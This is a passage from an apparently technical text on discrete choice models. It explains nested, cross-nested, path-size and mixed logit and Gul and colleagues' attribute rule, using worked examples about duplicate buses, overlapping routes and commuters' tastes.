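P(x from M) = P(nest of x) × P(x given its nest)

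For a nest m, let

W(m) = sum of exp(V(y)/λ) over every available option y in nest m

The two parts are then

P(nest m) = W(m)^λ / (sum of W(k)^λ over every nest k)

P(x given nest m) = exp(V(x)/λ) / W(m)

The number λ is the dissimilarity parameter, and each nest can have its own. At λ = 1 the errors within the nest are independent and the formula reduces to multinomial logit. As λ approaches 0 the errors become identical.

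The logarithm of W(m) is the nest's inclusive value. Multiplied by λ, it serves as the utility of the whole nest in the choice between nests. Apart from a constant, this product equals the utility the commuter can expect from the best option in the nest. Adding a bus raises the product, but by less when the buses are more alike.

A commuter who compares all three utilities at once and picks the highest has the same choice probabilities as one who chooses in two stages, as long as the errors have the correlations that nested logit assumes.

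Suppose the car and both buses have V = 0. Every exponential is then 1, so W is 1 for the car's nest and 2 for the buses' nest, and

P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ)

| λ | Correlation between the buses' errors | P(car) | P(each bus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If only one bus runs, λ cancels out and the car's probability is one half. With a λ of about 0.47, the model reproduces the fall in the car's share from 50 to 42 per cent when the tram was added.

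Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire give the correlation between the errors of two options in the same nest as 1 − λ². McFadden gave it as 1 − λ in 1978, but that can't be right. In the within-nest formula, the difference between the two errors is λ times as wide as it would be if they were independent, so its variance is λ² times as large. This ratio of variances equals one minus the correlation, so the correlation is 1 − λ².

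In nested logit, as in elimination by aspects, a ten-cent discount can matter more between two buses than between a bus and a car. If λ is 0.1 and the discount leads 95 per cent of commuters to choose the blue bus over an otherwise identical red one, it has added only 0.29 to the blue bus's V, because the within-nest formula divides V by λ. In a choice between only the blue bus and the car, the same 0.29 would raise the blue bus's share from 50 to 57 per cent.

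### Counting the copies

With n equally good buses, the car's probability is 1/(1 + n^λ), so n buses count as n^λ buses under the Luce rule. If λ is 0.5, ten buses count as 3.2 and a hundred count as 10, which gives the car a probability of 9 per cent. If λ is 0.1, a hundred buses count as 1.6 and the car's probability is 39 per cent. Unless λ is 0, the car's probability still approaches zero as more buses are added.

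McFadden worked out the limit as λ goes to 0. The nest's value becomes that of its best member, so two equal buses count exactly as one. But if one bus is even slightly better, every bus rider chooses it.

Giving duplicates less weight also helps the observer from the earlier example, who tries to tell a bus lover from a car lover. With ten buses on the menu and λ = 0.1, one bus ride favours "prefers buses" by a factor of 2.7, and one drive favours "prefers the car" by a factor of 3.4. Both are close to the correct value of 3, whereas the Luce rule gives 1.26 and 7.15.

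Steven Lerman's study of where households live in Washington, D.C., which McFadden analyses, provides an estimate of λ. Lerman's options were census tracts, each containing many homes. If all the homes in a tract have the same V, the tract's inclusive value grows with the logarithm of the number of homes, and the coefficient on that logarithm is λ. Lerman estimated it at 0.492, with a standard error of 0.094. A tract with four times as many homes as another was therefore about twice as likely to be chosen, other things equal. The estimate is about five standard errors from both 0 and 1, so the data fit neither a model that treats each tract as a single option (λ = 0) nor one that lists every home separately (λ = 1). Larger tracts might also attract households for other reasons, such as being better known, so I wouldn't read the figure as a pure measure of how alike the homes seem.

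### Where independence of irrelevant alternatives survives

Inside a nest, IIA holds. The odds of the red bus against the blue one are exp((V(red) − V(blue))/λ) whatever else is on the menu. It fails between a bus and an option in another nest, as the red-bus example requires. Suppose a commuter chooses among a car, a bicycle and a red bus with equal V, and the city adds a blue bus. With λ = 0.5 for the buses, the shares change as follows:

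| Option | Before | After | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 33% | 29% | 12% |
| Bicycle | 33% | 29% | 12% |
| Red bus | 33% | 21% | 38% |
| Blue bus | – | 21% | – |

The car and the bicycle lose the same fraction of their shares, so their odds stay at one to one. The odds between two nests never depend on a third nest, a property Train's textbook calls independence of irrelevant nests. Substitution is still proportional among alternatives that the analyst hasn't grouped into a nest. If the new buses appealed mainly to cyclists, the model would wrongly predict that the car and the bicycle lose the same fraction.

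Nested logit is easy to refute in principle. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021) point out in *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* that, under the model, any three options must include a pair whose relative odds are the same with and without the third, because either two of the options share a nest or all three are in different nests. If the odds change for all three pairs, no choice of nests can make the model fit.

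### Why λ lies between 0 and 1

A negative λ would make the buses as a group less attractive whenever another bus was added. λ can't exceed 1 because the correlation between two buses' utilities is 1 − λ², and shared errors can't make that correlation negative.

A λ above 1 can also break regularity, the requirement that a new option never raises another's share. Suppose λ is 2 and the car is chosen over the red bus 80 per cent of the time. Adding an identical blue bus quadruples the value of the bus nest and brings the buses' combined share to 50 per cent. The red bus's share then rises from 20 to 25 per cent, which no random utility model with fixed utilities allows.

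Kovach and Tserenjigmid stress that λ ≤ 1 is sufficient but not necessary for a random utility model. It guarantees consistency with random utility whatever the utilities are, but a λ slightly above 1 may still be consistent over the range of utilities people face. Train, McFadden and Ben-Akiva estimated a λ above 1 in 1987 and took it to mean that people switch more readily between nests than within them. Bram Foubert and Els Gijsbrechts also estimated a λ above 1 for products sold in bundles, where options in a nest may complement each other. In a 2016 study by Batley and Hess, the best-fitting parameter values violated regularity.

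An estimate of λ above 1 can therefore mean that the analyst drew the wrong nests or that people's choices don't fit a random utility model, and the analyst can't tell which from the estimate alone. Current estimation methods often cap λ at 1, which hides the problem. *On the Estimation of Multinomial Logit and Nested Logit Models* (2025) explains why estimation is difficult. If the analyst fixes λ and estimates only the utility coefficients, every local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum. Estimating λ at the same time can create local maxima that aren't global, so a program may stop at values that aren't the best. *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* (2026) tries to remove that risk, but it requires the analyst to set bounds for each λ, with an upper bound no higher than 1.

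### McFadden's generating function

Nested logit is one member of a family, the generalized extreme value models, and McFadden's 1978 paper contains a recipe for building any of them. Write y_i for exp(V_i), and choose a function G of all the y's that meets these conditions:

- G is never negative.
- Multiplying every y by the same number multiplies G by that number.
- If any single y grows without limit, so does G.
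- Raising one y never lowers G, and the mixed derivatives of G with respect to different options alternate in sign. The derivative for two options is never positive, the derivative for three is never negative, and so on.

The choice probabilities are then

P(i) = y_i · G_i / G

where G_i is the rate at which G rises with y_i. In other words, P(i) is the percentage by which G rises when y_i rises by 1 per cent. The probabilities add up to 1 because raising every y by 1 per cent raises G by 1 per cent. McFadden proved that any such G corresponds to a random utility model, and that the expected utility of the best option is the logarithm of G plus a constant of about 0.577. The condition on signs is there because the errors' joint distribution comes from G, and without it some combinations of errors could have negative probability.

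For multinomial logit, G is the plain sum of the y's. Each G_i is then 1, and the recipe gives y_i divided by the sum. For nested logit, G adds up the terms W(m)^λ, where W(m) is now the sum of y^(1/λ) over the nest. With the car, the two buses and λ = 0.5,

G = y_car + √(y_red² + y_blue²)

When all three y's are 1, G is 2.41. G rises with y_car at a rate of 1, so the car's probability is 1/2.41, or 0.41. It rises with y_red at a rate of 0.71, so the red bus's probability is 0.71/2.41, or 0.29, as in the table above. When y_blue increases, G rises more slowly with y_red, as the condition for two options requires. If λ were above 1, an increase in y_blue would make G rise faster with y_red, and the condition would fail.

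With this recipe, an analyst can model a new pattern of similarity by writing down a G and checking the conditions, without working out the error distribution. *Choice Probability Generating Functions* (Fosgerau, McFadden and Bierlaire, 2013) extended the idea to every random utility model in which the systematic part of utility is added to the error. Each of these models has a generating function whose partial derivatives give the choice probabilities, whether or not the errors follow an extreme value distribution.

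### Options that belong to several groups

Like a preference tree, a single set of nests can't group red and blue cars and buses by both colour and type of vehicle. Cross-nested logit lets an option belong to several nests at once. Each option i has a membership α_im in each nest m, and its memberships add up to 1. In one common version the generating function is

G = sum over nests m of (sum over options i of (α_im · y_i)^(1/λ))^λ

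Suppose the nests are cars, buses, red vehicles and blue vehicles, and each vehicle belongs half to its type nest and half to its colour nest. With equal V and λ = 0.5, when the options are a red car, a blue car and a red bus, the red car's share is 29 per cent and the other two have 35 per cent each. Adding a blue bus brings all four shares to 25 per cent. The blue bus takes about 10 points from each of the two vehicles that share its type or colour, but only about 4 from the red car, which shares neither.

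Other models in the family differ mainly in how their nests overlap. *Learning in Random Utility Models Via Online Decision Problems* (2025) lists several as special cases of one formula, including a model that gives every pair of options its own nest and one that groups options by their position in an order. Kenneth Small developed the ordered version for departure times, where leaving at 7:45 is more like leaving at 7:50 than leaving at 8:45.

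Kovach and Tserenjigmid proved that cross-nested logit can reproduce any set of nonzero choice probabilities if the analyst is free to choose the nests, the memberships and any positive λ. These include decoy effects and any other pattern that random utility models rule out. A good fit from the unrestricted model is therefore no evidence for it. The model makes predictions only when the analyst adds restrictions, such as which option belongs to which nest. Kovach and Tserenjigmid also note that even with λ at or below 1, cross-nested models can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes.

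In practice, the data are often insufficient to estimate so many parameters. Duncan, Watling and colleagues (2020) report in *Path Size Logit Route Choice Models* that when several route-choice studies tried to estimate the nesting coefficients of cross-nested logit, the model tended to collapse to multinomial logit.

### Overlapping routes

Choosing a route through a city raises the red-bus problem in a form where the analyst can measure similarity directly. Two routes that share most of their streets are near-duplicates, and a map shows how much they share. Path-size logit uses this measurement to correct the ordinary logit formula, without any nests:

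P(i) = PS_i · exp(V_i) / (sum of PS_j · exp(V_j) over every route j)

The path size PS_i is at most 1. To calculate it, take each stretch of route i, divide its length by the number of routes on the menu that use it, add up the results, and divide by the length of the route:

PS_i = sum over stretches a of route i of (length of a / length of i) × (1 / number of routes using a)

Suppose three routes are equal in length and quality, and two of them share 80 per cent of their length. Each of the overlapping routes has a path size of 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the separate route has a path size of 1. The separate route's probability is therefore 1/2.2, or 0.45, instead of the 0.33 that multinomial logit gives. If the two routes overlapped completely, each would have a path size of 0.5 and the separate route's probability would be one half. An older correction called C-logit subtracts a measure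 of overlap from each route's utility. Under its simplest settings, it gives the same probabilities as path-size logit when the overlap is zero or complete, and gives the separate route 0.47 when the overlap is 80 per cent.

Path-size logit divides the weight of a shared street equally among the routes that use it. Here it gives the same probabilities as elimination by aspects if each stretch of road is an aspect weighted by its length. It also counts a hundred exact copies of a route as one route, which nested logit does only when λ reaches 0. LESS, a Boltzmann model from robotics, discounts similar trajectories in much the same way.

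A weakness of the path-size correction is that it depends on which routes the analyst lists. Suppose two separate routes of equal quality each have a 50 per cent probability of being chosen, and the analyst adds a very long detour that nobody takes but that uses 80 per cent of the second route's streets. The second route's path size falls to 0.6, so its probability drops to 37.5 per cent and the first route's rises to 62.5 per cent. This violates regularity, because adding an option has raised the share of an existing one.

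*Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018) includes a generating function for path-size logit, so the model belongs to McFadden's family for any fixed list of routes. This result doesn't cover comparisons between two lists, because the path sizes change with the list.

Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire's version of the formula reduces the problem by counting a long route as less than one user of each street. A detour three times as long as the shortest route counts as a third of a user, and the second route then keeps 44 per cent. Duncan and colleagues go further by weighting each route by how likely people are to choose it relative to the route it overlaps. The detour then has almost no weight, and the 50–50 split returns. The probabilities now appear on both sides of the equation, so the analyst has to search for values that satisfy it. Duncan and colleagues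 proved that a solution always exists and gave conditions under which it is unique.

They also report that path-size corrections are the most common in practice, because they are quick to compute and their parameters are fairly easy to estimate. For example, in *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC*, Qian, Yin and colleagues (2026) used path-size logit on satellite-tracking data from 89,259 shared e-bike trips. They built the menus by combining observed routes with the shortest path, and they note that researchers still have no agreed way to generate menus.

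### What nested choice assumes about behaviour

Kovach and Tserenjigmid showed that the two properties described above, which textbooks use to characterize nested logit, define a broader class of choice rules, which they call nested stochastic choice. Under these rules, the odds within a nest are fixed, and the odds between two nests don't depend on a third. As in nested logit, a person picks an option within a nest by the Luce rule, but the value of a nest can be any function of which of its members are available.

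Nested stochastic choice can be characterised without assuming any nests, by defining similarity through behaviour. Two options are similar if IIA holds between them on every menu. The central axiom says that adding an option x to a menu must not change the odds of a against b if x is similar to both of them or to neither. Full IIA would also forbid a change when x is similar to only one of them, as the blue bus is similar to the red bus but not to the car. If at least three options are all dissimilar to each other and no probabilities are zero, people's choices satisfy the axiom if and only if they follow nested stochastic choice, and those choices determine the nests uniquely.

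Two options can be similar under this definition without being alike. If the only options are a car, a bicycle and two buses, the odds of choosing the car over the bicycle may be the same on every menu, because no other option closely resembles either one. The car and the bicycle then count as similar and share a nest.

Nested logit also assumes that each doubling of the number of equally good buses multiplies the odds of choosing a bus over the car by the same factor, 2^λ. In the elimination-by-aspects example, the buses share an aspect worth 1 and each colour is worth 0.1. These odds are then 1.1 with one bus, 1.2 with two and 1.4 with four, so the first doubling multiplies them by 1.09 and the second by 1.17. The two models can therefore give the same odds for one bus and for two buses but different odds for four, and an experiment that varies the number of near-copies could distinguish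 between them.

Nested stochastic choice also allows a person's interest in a nest to depend only on its most noticeable member. Adding an eye-catching but poor bus could then work much like a decoy, drawing attention to buses in general while most of the new riders choose the ordinary one. Nested logit with λ at or below 1 can't produce this effect.

### Who draws the nests

In most applications the analyst decides on the nests before looking at any choices, and the forecasts depend on that decision. Suppose travellers can reach either of two railway stations, A or B, by bus or by taxi, and a quarter of them choose each combination. Then the bus to station A stops running. With λ = 0.5, the two obvious ways of drawing the nests give these forecasts:

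| Option | Nests by station | Nests by mode |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi to A | 41% | 29% |
| Bus to B | 29% | 41% |
| Taxi to B | 29% | 29% |

Both models fit the original shares perfectly, so those shares can't be used to choose between them. *What is the market potential for on-demand services as a train station access mode?* (2021) reports a survey in which this problem arose, and estimates models with nests by station, nests by mode and cross-nesting. A model with two groups of travellers, each with its own nests, fitted better than the cross-nested one. If people differ in which options they regard as alike, no single set of nests is right for the whole population. People can also differ in how much they value each feature, which mixed logit represents with random coefficients.

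Nests are easy to choose when the copies are obvious. In Pitis's menu of eleven responses from a language model, ten are paraphrases of one another and clearly belong in one nest. With equal values and λ = 0.1, the remaining response would get 44 per cent, compared with 9 per cent under ordinary logit. Nests are harder to choose for cars, since an analyst could group them by brand, body type or country of origin.

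Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire wrote in the late 1990s that nobody had proposed a way to find the best nesting structure directly from data. Kovach and Tserenjigmid have since proposed one. For any set of nests, they measure how far the data violate IIA within each nest and how far the odds between two nests change when only other nests change. The best set has the smallest total violation. Seven options can be grouped into nests in 877 ways, but their method first ranks pairs of options by how much the odds between them vary, which leaves at most seven groupings to check.

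They tested the method on simulated choices among six options in two nests of three. It found the right nests in every trial when they added small random errors to the choice probabilities, and in 391 of 400 trials with the largest errors they tried. But the simulated people followed nested stochastic choice, so the test doesn't show what the method would find if people's categories overlapped.

The method also needs choices from many menus. *Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification* (2026) examines which menus a researcher should offer to identify both the nests and their dissimilarity parameters from the resulting choices. A shop can vary what it offers in this way, but a transport planner who sees each commuter choose from the same few options every morning has to rely on judgement about which options belong together.

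## Mixed logit and differences between people

When some commuters like driving and others like buses, a new bus can take its riders mainly from other buses, even if no commuter treats the buses as alike. In nested logit, this pattern comes from errors that similar options share, while in mixed logit it can come from differences between people.

Mixed logit is an average of multinomial logit models, one for each type of taste in the population, weighted by how common the type is:

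P(x from M) = sum over types t of g(t) · P_t(x from M)

Here g(t) is the proportion of people of type t, and P_t is the Boltzmann probability calculated from that type's utilities. If tastes vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral. If there are only a few types, econometricians call the model a latent class model.

### How a population can violate IIA when nobody in it does

Suppose half the commuters in a town give the car a utility of m and the other half give it −m. Every bus has a utility of 0 for everyone, and β is 1. The car's share against one bus is then 50 per cent whatever m is. Adding an identical second bus gives these shares:

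| m | Car lovers who drive | Bus lovers who drive | Everyone who drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 79% | 6% | 43% |
| 4 | 96% | 1% | 49% |

Each commuter obeys the Luce rule, so the new bus reduces that person's probabilities of choosing the car and the red bus by the same fraction. At m = 2 that fraction is 11 per cent for car lovers and 47 per cent for bus lovers. Most drivers are car lovers and most riders of the red bus are bus lovers, so the car loses 15 per cent of its share and the red bus loses 43 per cent. The town's odds of car against red bus rise from 1 to about 1.5, although no commuter's own odds have changed.

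The mixed logit fix works less well as more duplicates are added. At m = 4, the car's share is 42 per cent against ten buses but only 18 per cent against a hundred, because with that many buses even the car lovers take a bus most mornings.

Train (2003), in *Mixed Logit*, traces the first applications of mixed logit to two 1980 studies of car demand. These studies used market shares, so the researchers had to calculate the average only once for the whole market. Mixed logit became widely used later, because data on individual customers require a separate average for each person, which became practical only with faster computers and better simulation methods.

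### What McFadden and Train proved

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that mixed logit can approximate almost any random utility model. Suppose people choose the option with the highest utility, and an option's utility is a continuous function of its observed features, the person's observed characteristics and unobserved random influences. Suppose also that ties have probability zero, menus have a maximum size, and all the options differ in their observed features. Then for any margin of error, however small, some mixed logit model matches the true choice probabilities to within that margin on every menu.

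The proof replaces the true utility function with a polynomial in the observed features. Its random coefficients represent the unobserved influences, so each combination of coefficients is a type of person. McFadden and Train then add a Gumbel error to each option, which makes every type a logit chooser, and shrink the errors until they almost never change which option comes first. In the table above, raising m has the same effect as shrinking the errors, and it brings the car's share close to one half. The theorem therefore doesn't require people to choose by the Luce rule. In the limit, each type has a nearly fixed ranking, and nearly all the randomness comes from not knowing a person's type.

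Two exact copies of a bus fall outside the theorem's conditions because they have the same features and always tie. The example shows that mixed logit can still handle them if the commuters' preferences between car and bus are strong enough.

McFadden and Train note two limits of the theorem. It doesn't specify which features to include or what distribution of tastes to assume, though they cite simulation studies in which fairly simple features and distributions worked well. It also doesn't guarantee that the data can determine the model. If a survey finds that exactly half of commuters drive whether there is one bus or two, the best-fitting m in our example is infinite, and an estimation program would keep increasing it. McFadden and Train consider such estimates rare in practice, because a real model always misses some influences on choice.

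The freedom to add polynomial terms matters a great deal. Most applied studies use only the features in their data, such as price and size, and *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) shows what they lose. For a fixed set of options, a model with random coefficients can approximate every random utility model across menus only if the number of features is at least one less than the number of options. (The exact condition is that no option's list of features is a weighted average of the others', with negative weights allowed.)

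For example, suppose a small, a medium and a large car differ in only one recorded feature, size, and buyers differ only in how much they like size. Leaving the Gumbel errors aside, the medium car's utility minus the average utility of the other two is then the same for every buyer. If that difference is positive, nobody ranks the medium car last, and if it is negative, nobody ranks it first. The model therefore cannot represent a market where some buyers rank the medium car first and others rank it last, whatever distribution of tastes the analyst chooses. Adding the square of size as a second feature removes the restriction.

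In the extreme case of identical buses, where both have the same fare and travel time in the data, the odds of red against blue are the same for every type of commuter. IIA then holds between the two buses for the whole town too, so the model can't represent commuters who care about colour.

*Approximating Choice Data* tests the restriction on sales of four DVDs, each described by two features. The usual kind of mixed logit could not closely approximate half of the possible rankings of the four, and it ruled out any large movement of buyers between certain pairs. A shop that relied on it could drop the wrong DVD. In one constructed market, a quarter of customers will buy only one particular DVD, but the model may predict that they would buy one of the others if the shop dropped it.

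### A shared random term in place of a nest

The types in a mixed logit model can differ in how much they like a whole group of options. This gives the error-components version, which EPFL's *Mixtures of models* uses to mimic nested logit. The analyst adds one random term to the utility of every option in a nest:

U(red bus) = V(red bus) + σξ + (an independent Gumbel error)

U(blue bus) = V(blue bus) + σξ + (another independent Gumbel error)

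Here ξ is a single draw from the standard normal distribution, shared by both buses, and σ sets how strongly it affects their utility. A high ξ makes both buses more attractive. With β = 1, the Gumbel errors have a variance of about 1.64, so the correlation between the buses' total errors is σ²/(σ² + 1.64). If the car and both buses have equal V, the car's share is 33 per cent at σ = 0, 40 per cent at σ = 2 and 44 per cent at σ = 4. An option can have several such terms, so a red bus can share one with other buses and another with other red vehicles.

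These probabilities have no simple formula, and analysts estimate them by simulation:

1. Start with a trial value of σ and of the other parameters.
2. For each person in the data, draw many values of ξ.
3. For each draw, calculate the ordinary logit probability of the choice that person made.
4. Average the probabilities over the draws, take the logarithm and add up the results for everyone.
5. Adjust the parameters and repeat with the same draws until the total stops rising.

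Suppose the draws for a commuter who drove are −1, 0 and 1, with σ = 2 and two buses. The logit probabilities of the car are 0.79, 0.33 and 0.06, which average 0.39, close to the exact 0.40. Real studies use far more draws, because the logarithm of a noisy average is biased. McFadden and Train require the number of draws to grow faster than the square root of the sample size. If analysts changed the draws at every step, the total log-likelihood would also change because of the draws alone.

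David Brownstone and Train used the method in *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns* to study demand for electric and gas-powered cars in California. Each of 4,654 people chose among six hypothetical vehicles. One random term in the model was shared by all non-electric vehicles. Its estimated standard deviation was 2.5, about twice that of a Gumbel error, so these vehicles competed mainly with one another.

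McFadden and Train re-examined these estimates and thought the random terms were too large to reflect differences in taste alone. They suspected that the terms also captured correlation in unrecorded features of the vehicles. They found that several different combinations of random terms fitted about equally well, which they attributed partly to how hard it is to recover the structure of unobserved utility from choices.

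### Lasting tastes and passing moods

The shares in the town of car lovers and bus lovers could also arise if all commuters were alike but their tastes varied from day to day. Suppose each commuter wakes up every morning in either a driving mood, which gives the car a utility of 2, or a bus mood, which gives it −2, with equal probability. The car's share is again 50 per cent against one bus and 43 per cent against two, because the formula is the same. The only difference is that each person's type is now drawn every morning instead of once.

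| | Lasting tastes | Passing moods |
|---|---|---|
| Town's car share, one bus | 50% | 50% |
| Town's car share, two buses | 43% | 43% |
| Commuters who make the same choice on two mornings, one bus | 79% | 50% |
| Chance that today's bus rider takes the bus tomorrow, one bus | 79% | 50% |

Data with one choice per person can't separate the two accounts, and even detecting that tastes vary is hard with such data. McFadden and Train simulated 1,000 people choosing among three options. The coefficient on one feature was 1.5 for half the people and −0.5 for the other half. Their test for random tastes, designed to have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, detected the variation only 8 per cent of the time, because the variation looked much like additional Gumbel noise. In a second simulation, where half the people cared about only one feature and half about only another, the test detected the variation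 40 per cent of the time.

Repeated choices help, as the last two rows of the table show, but they leave some ambiguity. A commuter who happens to buy a monthly bus pass will keep taking the bus even without a lasting preference for it. McFadden and Train note that when past choices affect later ones and tastes also vary, the analyst faces a further problem, because people were making choices before data collection began. A mood can also last for days, so when someone answers a dozen survey questions in one sitting, the analyst may mistake a consistent mood for taste.

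A more direct test is to offer the same person one bus on some mornings and two on others. By the earlier calculation for groups of people, about 65 mornings with each menu give an even chance of distinguishing a Luce chooser from someone who treats the two buses as copies of each other.

Some evidence suggests that differences between people don't fully explain failures of IIA. Correa's *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* found significant violations in judgments of similarity, both on menus designed to produce them and on random menus. A separate test found that the population was homogeneous, which suggests that interactions among the options on a menu caused the violations. However, judging similarity is a different task from choosing what one wants, so tastes may vary more in ordinary choices.

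In *A Probit model with Structured Covariance for Similarity Effects*, Dotson, Howell and colleagues (2018) instead model the correlation between two products' errors directly, as a function of how similar the products are. This improved predictions and gave more realistic estimates of which products would lose sales to a new one. Similarity in overall utility mattered as well as similarity in features, so two products could compete closely because buyers found them about equally good.

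### Inferring one person's rewards

Whether the car's 43 per cent share comes from lasting tastes or passing moods may not matter for forecasting a town's traffic, but it matters a great deal for learning what one commuter values.

Mixed logit has a standard method for estimating an individual's tastes. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, first estimate the distribution of tastes in the population and then use it as a prior for each person. They update this prior by Bayes' rule, multiplying it by the ordinary logit probability of each choice the person made.

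Revelt and Train tested the method on 300 simulated customers, inferring two tastes for each from repeated choices among three options. The average error in an estimated taste was 0.8 before any choices were observed. It fell to about 0.72 after one choice, 0.45 after ten and 0.25 after fifty.

Revelt and Train also applied the method to a survey that the Research Triangle Institute had run for the Electric Power Research Institute, in which 361 real customers each chose among four hypothetical electricity suppliers between 8 and 12 times. They held back each person's last choice and predicted it from the others. Using only the population's tastes, the model gave an average probability of 0.35 to the supplier the customer actually chose. Adding the customer's earlier choices raised this to 0.50. The prediction improved for 260 customers and got worse for the other 101, perhaps because the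 last question sometimes involved a trade-off that the earlier ones hadn't.

This is good evidence that a person's past choices reveal a lot about their tastes. We can learn little from it about duplicate options, because the simulated customers were built to choose by a logit model and the four suppliers differed in price, contract length and reputation.

When a menu does contain copies, the method carries the red-bus error into each person's estimate, because every factor in the product counts the buses separately. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a bus, treats the two buses as one option, and so drives on half of all mornings. The observer's prior for the car's utility is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so the most probable value starts at 0, which is correct. After ten mornings with five drives it is 0.49, and after a hundred with fifty drives it is 0.67.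 With more mornings it approaches 0.69, the same false preference for the car that the Luce rule produced earlier, so even a well-estimated population prior only delays the error.

Averaging over people can't help here, because there is only one commuter, whose tastes don't change. The correction has to be made within the commuter's own choice probabilities, for example by adding a random term, shared by both buses, that the model redraws every morning. The fitted utility of the car is still 0.69, but it has less effect on the choice as σ, the spread of the bus term, grows. If the blue bus stops running, the commuter will drive on 50 per cent of mornings. The observer predicts 67 per cent at σ = 0, 60 per cent at σ = 2 and 56 per cent at σ = 4.

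As with the value of a shared aspect in Tversky's model, the two-bus menu alone can't determine σ, so the observer also needs the same commuter's choices from a second menu. Using σ from a model of the whole town is risky, because it may reflect lasting differences between people who each treat the buses as separate options. Suppose one of these people drives on half of mornings when one bus runs and on a third when two do. With the town's σ, the model would wrongly predict that this commuter still drives on 40 per cent or more of mornings after the second bus arrives.

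## The attribute rule and duplicates defined by behaviour

Elimination by aspects, nested logit and mixed logit with a shared random term all require the analyst to specify what the options have in common. Gul and colleagues use the choice probabilities to work out which options the chooser treats as alike. In their view, this depends on the chooser, so having the same engine and seats doesn't make two buses alike to a commuter who cares only about colour. Their choice rule, the attribute rule, assigns Luce's fixed values to attributes rather than options.

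### An attribute first, then an option

Under the attribute rule, a person picks one of the attributes present on the menu by a Luce rule, and then picks an option with that attribute by a second Luce rule:

P(x from M) = sum over attributes k present on M of [w(k) / W(M)] × [η(k, x) / η(k, M)]

Here w(k) is the value of attribute k, and W(M) is the total value of all the attributes that at least one option on the menu has. The intensity η(k, x) is a whole number that measures how strongly option x has attribute k, and it is 0 if x lacks the attribute. The sum of these intensities over the menu is η(k, M). If no two options share an attribute, the formula reduces to the Luce rule.

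Gul and colleagues illustrate the rule with a train and buses in three colours. Being a bus is worth 3, being a train is worth 2, and each vehicle has its attribute with intensity 1. When the menu is the train and one bus, the person picks the bus attribute, and so the bus, with probability 0.6. When the menu is the train and all three buses, the person still picks the bus attribute with probability 0.6, but the buses share this equally, so each is chosen with probability 0.2. The train is chosen with probability 0.4 from both menus. A Luce rule that matches the choices between pairs would lower the train's probability to 2/11, or about 0.18, when all three buses are available.

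In another of their examples, airline R flies to two destinations, S flies only to the first, and T flies only to the second. The traveller is equally likely to want either destination and doesn't care about the airline, so each destination is an attribute worth 1.

| Menu | If the traveller picks the first destination | If the traveller picks the second destination | P(R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, S | R or S, evenly | R | 3/4 |
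| R, T | R | R or T, evenly | 3/4 |
| R, S, T | R or S, evenly | R or T, evenly | 1/2 |

A Luce rule can match the first two rows only if it gives R three times the value of S or T, which makes R's probability 3/5 on the full menu. The attribute rule gives R 1/2. It leaves S at 1/4 when T is added to a menu of R and S, because T competes only for people going to the second destination, all of whom were flying with R.

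The intensities allow one option to do well against a particular rival. Suppose three attributes are worth 1 each, and three options have them with these intensities:

| | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Option Y | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Option Z | 0 | 1 | 4 |

X beats Y with probability (4/5 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.6. By the same calculation, Y beats Z and Z beats X with probability 0.6, so people's majority choices form a cycle. Such cycles can't occur if every intensity is 0 or 1.

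Intensities matter only among options that share the attribute. Suppose the car and bus attributes are each worth 1, and a discounted blue bus has an intensity of 19 and an ordinary red bus an intensity of 1. The commuter then takes the blue bus over the red one 95 per cent of the time, but takes either bus over the car half the time. That seems about right for a ten-cent discount, though it seems wrong if one bus breaks down every other day, because that bus would still be chosen over the car half the time. To make quality count against the car, the analyst has to give the better bus a further attribute of its own.

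### When one set of options duplicates another

Gul and colleagues call two sets of options, A and B, duplicates if, for every set C of other options, each option in C is chosen with the same probability from the menu made of A and C as from the menu made of B and C.

By this definition, S and T together are a duplicate of R, although neither is a duplicate alone. Suppose a fourth airline, U, also flies to the first destination. Its probability is 1/4 both against R and against S and T together. McFadden's advice to merge duplicates can't handle this case, because it would require merging R with both S and T, which have nothing in common.

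Two buses, however, don't duplicate one. Replacing the red bus with a blue one and a yellow one doesn't change the train's share of travellers, but it lowers a green bus's share of the bus riders from a half to a third.

The test can't distinguish copies from options that are merely equally good. If someone follows the Luce rule and values the car and the bicycle equally, replacing one with the other never changes the probability of a third option, so the two are duplicates by the definition. But adding the bicycle to a menu that already has the car lowers the probability of every other option. To find out whether two options are copies, an observer therefore has to offer them together as well as exchange them. Gul and colleagues use a separate axiom for the test in which both are offered.

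### The axioms

The paper starts from a condition called independence. It requires that if people choose from a set of options A at least as often as from a set B when each faces the same rivals, they also do so when both face any other set of rivals. Theorem 1 shows that, with enough variety in the options, only Luce rules satisfy this condition.

The choice probabilities in the bus example violate independence. Against a blue bus, the red bus is chosen with probability 1/2 and the train, offered in its place, with probability 0.4, so the red bus ranks higher. Against a blue and a yellow bus, the red bus's probability falls to 1/3 while the train's stays at 0.4, so the train ranks higher. The rival buses resemble the red bus but not the train.

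The attribute rule's axioms exclude such comparisons by means of a notion of overlap. Two sets overlap if they have an option in common, or if a duplicate of one has an option in common with a duplicate of the other. R overlaps with S, for example, because the set of S and T duplicates R and contains S. The axioms are:

- Weak independence: independence holds as long as the rivals don't overlap with A or B.
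- Elimination of duplicates: adding a duplicate of something already on the menu doesn't change the probability of any option that doesn't overlap with it.

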